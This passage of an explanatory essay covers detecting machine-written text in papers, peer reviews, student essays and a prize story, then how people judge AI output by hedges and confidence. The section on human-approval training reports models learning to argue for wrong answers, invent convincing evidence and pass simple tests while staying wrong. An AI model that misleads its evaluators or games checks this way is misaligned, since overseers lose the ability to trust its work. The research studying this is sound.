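Under this rule, arXiv doesn't need to confirm who wrote a paper, because an invented reference shows that the authors didn't check it, whether it came from a chatbot or a careless colleague. Most papers written with a chatbot contain no invented references. According to The Next Web, a study of 2.5 million biomedical papers found at least one fake reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. That 2026 rate is about 0.4%, whereas Lee cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from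 December 2025 contain chatbot vocabulary. The low rate would be a problem if arXiv wanted to find all chatbot use, but it is looking only for unchecked output.

Invented references may become less useful as evidence of machine writing. Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, finds that research tools almost never produce invented references if they retrieve real papers and use code to verify citations. The remaining errors, such as citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, are harder to catch. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that anyone can police even invented references at arXiv's scale.

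### Peer reviews at ICLR 2026

The best-known case in peer review began with the style of reviews that Graham Neubig, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, received for his work at ICLR, a major AI conference. The reviews were "very verbose with lots of bullet points" and asked for unusual statistical analyses. daily.dev's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025) reports that he offered a reward to anyone who could scan all the submissions and reviews, and that Pangram did so and rated 21% of 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated.

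Pangram flagged about 15,900 of the 75,800 reviews. Pangram sells the detector, and nobody confirmed who wrote the reviews, but the detector's ordinary errors are unlikely to explain a number this high. Saha and colleagues found that it flagged 3% of reviews that people wrote and a chatbot polished. At that rate, it would have flagged only about 2,300 reviews even if all 75,800 had been written that way.

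ICLR (2025) announced that it would use detectors to choose which papers and reviews to check, but would reject a paper only if a person found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. The organizers ran two detectors on the reviews and told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, which reviews both detectors had labeled as entirely machine-written. The chairs treated this as one aspect of a review's quality. ICLR explains in its retrospective that the organizers did not want to punish reviewers who made sound judgments but used a chatbot for the wording. Reviewers will lose their role if chairs repeatedly flag their work as poor.

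For papers, the organizers used software that looked up every reference. It made many mistakes, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so the conference rejected a paper with flagged references only after at least three people had checked it. Authors could also appeal. ICLR rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions without full review, but this figure covers every kind of violation.

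### Students who challenged the finding

Adelphi University in New York disciplined a student, Orion Newby, over a history essay that his professor had called "too advanced" for him, according to Particle.news' *Student Sues Adelphi Over AI-Plagiarism Finding on History Essay*. Turnitin's AI detector had also reportedly given the essay a score of 100%. Newby received a zero and had to take a course on plagiarism.

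Adelphi student Orion Newby sued over an accusation of AI plagiarism. In January 2026 a judge called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record, Newsday reports. That quotation concerns the university's decision, and a judge can overturn a finding for lack of evidence without settling who wrote the essay. However, CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found he had not used AI, and that he proved the essay was his own work, done with help from the university's tutors.

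A student at the University of Houston-Downtown also had an F overturned on appeal in October 2026, according to *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026). A successful appeal doesn't necessarily prove who wrote the work either.

The same month, a master's student in Dubai lost his case. Ali (2026), in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*, reports that the university had dismissed him after an investigator concluded that he had used AI for parts of his law thesis and copied other material without proper acknowledgment. The student argued that detection software was unreliable, but the Court of Cassation ruled that such doubts didn't invalidate the other evidence. An expert had found fabricated or inaccurate references, including court rulings that didn't exist. These references supported a finding of misconduct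 even without the detection software, so the court did not need to decide how much of the thesis a chatbot had written.

### A prizewinning story

The most difficult case involved a text with no reported hard traces. In May 2026 the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize for "The Serpent in the Grove". Critics on social media pointed to its "not X, but Y" constructions, lists of three and unusually polished lines, according to AInauten's *Short story accused of being AI-written wins overall Commonwealth prize*. Others posted Pangram reports that rated the text 100% AI-written (*What do the Commonwealth Writers Prize AI allegations mean for prizes*, 2026).

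The patterns are weak evidence. *Saying More Than They Know* found that groups of three are only about twice as common in machine texts as in texts by human experts. The critics had also picked out the passages that looked suspicious. The Pangram score is stronger evidence. A research scientist at the company told Scroll.in that no stories from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written. Earlier stories from the same prize are a good comparison, because if the detector flagged none of them, it is probably not reacting to literary style in general.

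Sigrid Rausing, the publisher of Granta, which had printed the story, asked Claude whether AI had generated it. Claude's answer is weak evidence, since Laubrock found that language models identify authorship poorly when asked directly. Rausing said that "perhaps we never will know", according to *Doubts Raised Over Winner of Short Story Prize*.

In a month-long review, the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed the regional winners and examined their drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and was satisfied that AI had not written the stories. Farook (2026) explains in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation avoided AI detectors because of concerns about consent and unpublished work. Those concerns are a good reason not to upload thousands of unpublished entries, but they apply less to the winning stories, which Granta had already published.

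Nazir then won the overall prize. The foundation had better evidence about how the story was written than its critics did, but drafts can't prove where every sentence came from, and no outsider has confirmed the foundation's conclusion. Before the review, Lovelace had objected in *Story award rejects claim winner used AI, despite mounting evidence* that the foundation was relying on authors' assurances.

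Other writers may not get such a review. *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million after allegations* (Duke, 2026) reports that a PhD student at Southern Methodist University lost his deal after an editor accused him of using AI for parts of the work.

### Who bears the errors

The detector's 80 wrong accusations could fall unevenly on the honest students. If all 80 fell on the tenth whose style is closest to a chatbot's, the false positive rate would be 10% for those students and zero for the rest. A student in that group who hands in ten essays would then have a 65% chance of at least one false accusation, if the errors are independent.

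The best-known evidence that detectors misjudge some groups more than others concerns people writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays but made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. When ChatGPT rewrote the test essays with richer vocabulary, the rate fell to about 12%. Many early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of machine text, and learners with a small vocabulary write predictably.

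Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) challenged this in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*. They built detectors using essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found no bias against non-native speakers. Developers can therefore avoid the bias when they train on suitable essays, but some commercial detectors may still have it. The finding also doesn't apply to teachers who become suspicious because a student's English seems too good.

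Other groups may also be at risk of false accusations. *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat* reports that Newby is on the autism spectrum, though one case can't show that autistic students are falsely accused more often. Wikipedia's editors warn that mixing casual and formal language, which some people take as a sign of AI, may reflect youth or neurodivergence. They add that false accusations can drive away new contributors.

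Some people change their writing before anyone accuses them. *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (Pal, 2026) describes writers who are rethinking their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation because polished prose can look machine-written. Drucker's interviewee, however, has a colleague who refuses to give up the em dash "just because AI exists".

The colleague may be making the safer choice, now that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models use fewer em dashes than people do. A writer who suddenly adopts plainer sentences and a few typos also weakens a useful defense, because Wikipedia's editors count a style that hasn't changed since before ChatGPT as evidence that the newer work is human too.

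### Should style start an inquiry?

The argument for using style as a reason to investigate is that hard traces miss most machine text. Neubig's suspicion about a few wordy reviews led to a scan that found a problem across a whole conference. Using style this way also does less harm than treating it as proof, if the next step is a fair conversation. Wikipedia's editors suggest asking a contributor how a nonexistent web address got into an article, since someone who mistyped it can usually supply the right one.

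Suppose an inquiry clears 90% of the honest students it investigates and confirms 70% of the machine-written essays. If the university investigated the essays flagged by the 95% detector, it would make 1,330 correct findings of guilt and 8 wrong ones. If it investigated the essays the outdated reader suspected, it would make 210 correct findings and 80 wrong ones, which is as many students as the detector would wrongly accuse with no inquiry.

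Opponents of using style at all can point to the other 720 honest students, who must defend themselves before the university clears them. The inquiry may also be less reliable than the calculation assumes, because an investigator who has seen a score of 100% may treat missing drafts as evidence of guilt. An institution can often check what it cares about without guessing who wrote the text. ICLR looked up the references in every submission, and a university could ask a random sample of students to explain their essays, which would spread the burden evenly.

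Comparing a trigger with a random sample of the same size is a good way to test whether it is worth using. Of the 1,980 essays the detector flags, 1,900 are machine-written, compared with about 396 in a random sample, so an institution would be reluctant to stop using it. The outdated reader flags 1,100 essays, of which 300 are machine-written. That is only 80 more than in a random sample, and suspicion falls on anyone who happens to write like an old chatbot. An institution that wants to use style therefore needs to test its tells regularly on current models and on its own writers' work, and to base any punishment on other evidence.

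## Hedging and other warning signs in supervising AI

A programmer who reviews an AI agent's code knows that a machine wrote it and needs to find out whether it works. Checking everything takes time, so people often judge an AI's work by surface signs, such as how sure it sounds or how long its explanation is. These signs can become unreliable, much as the tells of machine authorship do.

Hedging can help readers spot machine text, and it may also warn them of errors. GPT-6 Astra's frequent "not necessarily" helps a reader recognize the model, but if a model hedges more when it is wrong, its hedges also show which claims to check. *Saying More Than They Know* distinguishes hedges that tie a claim to evidence, such as "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which only sounds careful. It found performed hesitancy about twice as often in machine texts as in human ones, but the prompts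 had told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which may have produced some of these hedges.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 30 are wrong. It hedges 20 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, so a hedged answer has a 67% chance of being wrong, compared with 14% for an unhedged one. If someone removes every hedge to make the answers sound human, or hedges every answer to make them sound careful, the reader knows only that 30% are wrong. The humanizing file described earlier removes this kind of warning when it changes "sometime in the 1990s" to 1994.

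### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The table shows two invented models that state the same confidence but differ in accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Correct, model A | Correct, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 90% | 70% |
| 70% | 30 | 70% | 50% |
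| 50% | 20 | 50% | 50% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, while model B is overconfident. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers. For model B it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.16.

Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. Model A is right 76% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer 76% confidence. But a supervisor couldn't use that confidence to tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

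### How people respond to hedges

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023. The AI was wrong on four questions. In two groups, it hedged half its answers.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
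|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy significantly, while impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not significant. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw hedged answers still did much worse than people who had no AI.

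Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was right. The hedges helped by making people more cautious. In the first-person group, participants reported relying on their own web search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when it was right. That is a net gain when an AI is wrong half the time, but if those effects stayed the same, adding such hedges at random would make people less accurate whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time.

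First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, lowering their average rating from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. A company that trains its models to please users therefore has a reason to remove hedges, whether or not they are accurate.

Hedges can help much more if they appear in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed recorded moves from a puzzle to 210 people. In the puzzle, a person describes a piece, and an AI that can see the pieces places it. With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece to every message and a hedge to wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

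That is a best case, because the researchers knew which moves were wrong. They also placed hedges using the model's own uncertainty, which separated right from wrong moves with an AUROC of only about 0.55. People deferred to these hedges without making better decisions, and the researchers conclude that they can do more harm than good.

### Longer explanations sound more reliable

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence with the impression their explanations give. They measured internal confidence by the probabilities that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o assigned to their answers. Across several experiments, 301 people read the explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

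The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the ordinary explanations. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that readers did not get from the explanations.

The team then varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than short ones, and short ones more than a single sentence of about nine words that said only how sure the model was. But the extra text didn't help them judge the answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

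To see whether better wording would help, the researchers kept only the judgments in which the explanation's wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most participants didn't know enough to correct the model when they doubted it.

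### Confidence in current models

The experiments by Kim, Steyvers and their colleagues used models that are now several generations old. Newer models can state their confidence fairly well when asked for a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

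Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. But five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, scored 0.367. The Brier score reflects knowledge as well as calibration, since the random guesser is perfectly calibrated and models that score below 0.1875 do so partly by knowing more answers.

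Most users never ask for a number and see only the hedges a model adds unprompted. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested these hedges in five open-weight models. They asked 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once without a key detail, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong.

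Across complete and incomplete questions, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge is therefore evidence of an error (likelihood ratio 2.2), but about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedging separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). The models hedged wrong answers about as often when the question was incomplete as when it was complete. The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

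A model's choice of hedge is not very informative about its confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked 13 models the same questions repeatedly and treated a claim as confident if the model's other answers rarely contradicted it. They then calculated the average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the claims made with each hedging phrase. For GPT-5, these averages were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets.

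Models did rank their phrases in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but partly because they were more confident in sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for one of the Qwen models. Readers make finer distinctions between phrases, and in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) they relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's".

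The problem seems to lie between what a model represents internally and what it writes. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is correct, but the confidence they state follows a different internal direction, almost at right angles to that signal. Shifting the stated confidence to match the signal greatly reduced the calibration error.

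### Training on human approval

If people prefer answers that sound right, training on their ratings could make errors harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of the preference training described earlier. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model's reward came from software that imitated human ratings. The second was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, a stand-in for the quick checks that human evaluators make.

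Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, more than most people can read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely partly on the model's argument. The table shows how often they accepted wrong work, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
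|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages | General chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Evaluators wrote their own tests for the programs, but some wrong programs passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model's errors misled people far less often.

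These numbers may be unreliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. The original study therefore describes a plausible danger, but its numbers are a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary training. Similar pressure on the reasoning that models write out before answering can make that reasoning less informative.

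### Where the comparison with authorship tells fails

"Delve" became less useful for spotting machine text when people started to penalize it, even though chatbot use kept growing. Training can make hedges a less useful sign of error in the same way. Penalizing hedges can remove them without removing the errors they marked, and rewarding them can spread them to correct answers.

But a developer can also reward the link itself. Nobody can usually find out later who wrote an anonymous essay, while many answers can be checked. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q, with the reward

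R = y − (q − y)²

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The expected reward is 0.40 if the model states 100% confidence, 0.45 if it states 50%, and 0.49 if it states 70%. Bluffing and constant hedging therefore both lower the model's expected reward.

The model can't gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, either. That earns 0, while an honest answer with a chance p of being right earns p² on average. With a logarithmic penalty, the deliberately wrong answer could be the better choice, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic rule, but to score confidence in an answer the model has already given.

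Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

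Rewarding only right answers made calibration worse on tasks the model wasn't trained on, because a lucky guess earned as much as a well-founded answer. Adding the confidence term almost eliminated calibration error on the trained task and halved it elsewhere, with hardly any loss of accuracy. But the AUROC on the trained task was only 0.69, so the model's confidence still often failed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

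This kind of training has other limits. A model learns only from the confidence levels it tries, so one that nearly always states the same level may learn little, according to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The method also requires answers that someone can check. For a business plan or a long legal analysis, the reward would probably have to come from human judgment, which would again reward the model for winning approval. A model that gives accurate percentages when asked may also still write misleading hedges in ordinary prose.

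### Checking facts and actions instead

Where checks are easy and complete, supervisors should ignore style and look up the facts, run the code, and inspect what an agent actually did. For example, a program that fails its tests is wrong even if its documentation sounds confident.

Supervisors seldom have time to check everything, though, and hedges can help them choose what to check even if hedging is only a weak sign of error. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the model hedges as often as those in Sadi and colleagues' study, so that it hedges 74 wrong answers and 78 right ones. Checking those 152 answers would find 74 errors, compared with about 46 in a random sample of the same size. But the other 226 errors are in answers without a hedge, so a supervisor who skipped answers that sound confident would miss most of the errors.

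Warnings can also lead people to check less. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with the AI more when the display showed uncertainty token by token. When it showed uncertainty about relations instead, they clicked fewer links and searched the web less. Participants apparently treated the AI's account of its own uncertainty as a substitute for outside evidence.

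Factual checks can fail under optimization too. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming task ran the code, but the model had learned to pass simple tests like theirs. Supervisors can put more trust in tests that include the difficult cases a hurried person would leave out, and that don't resemble tests the developer used as a training reward.
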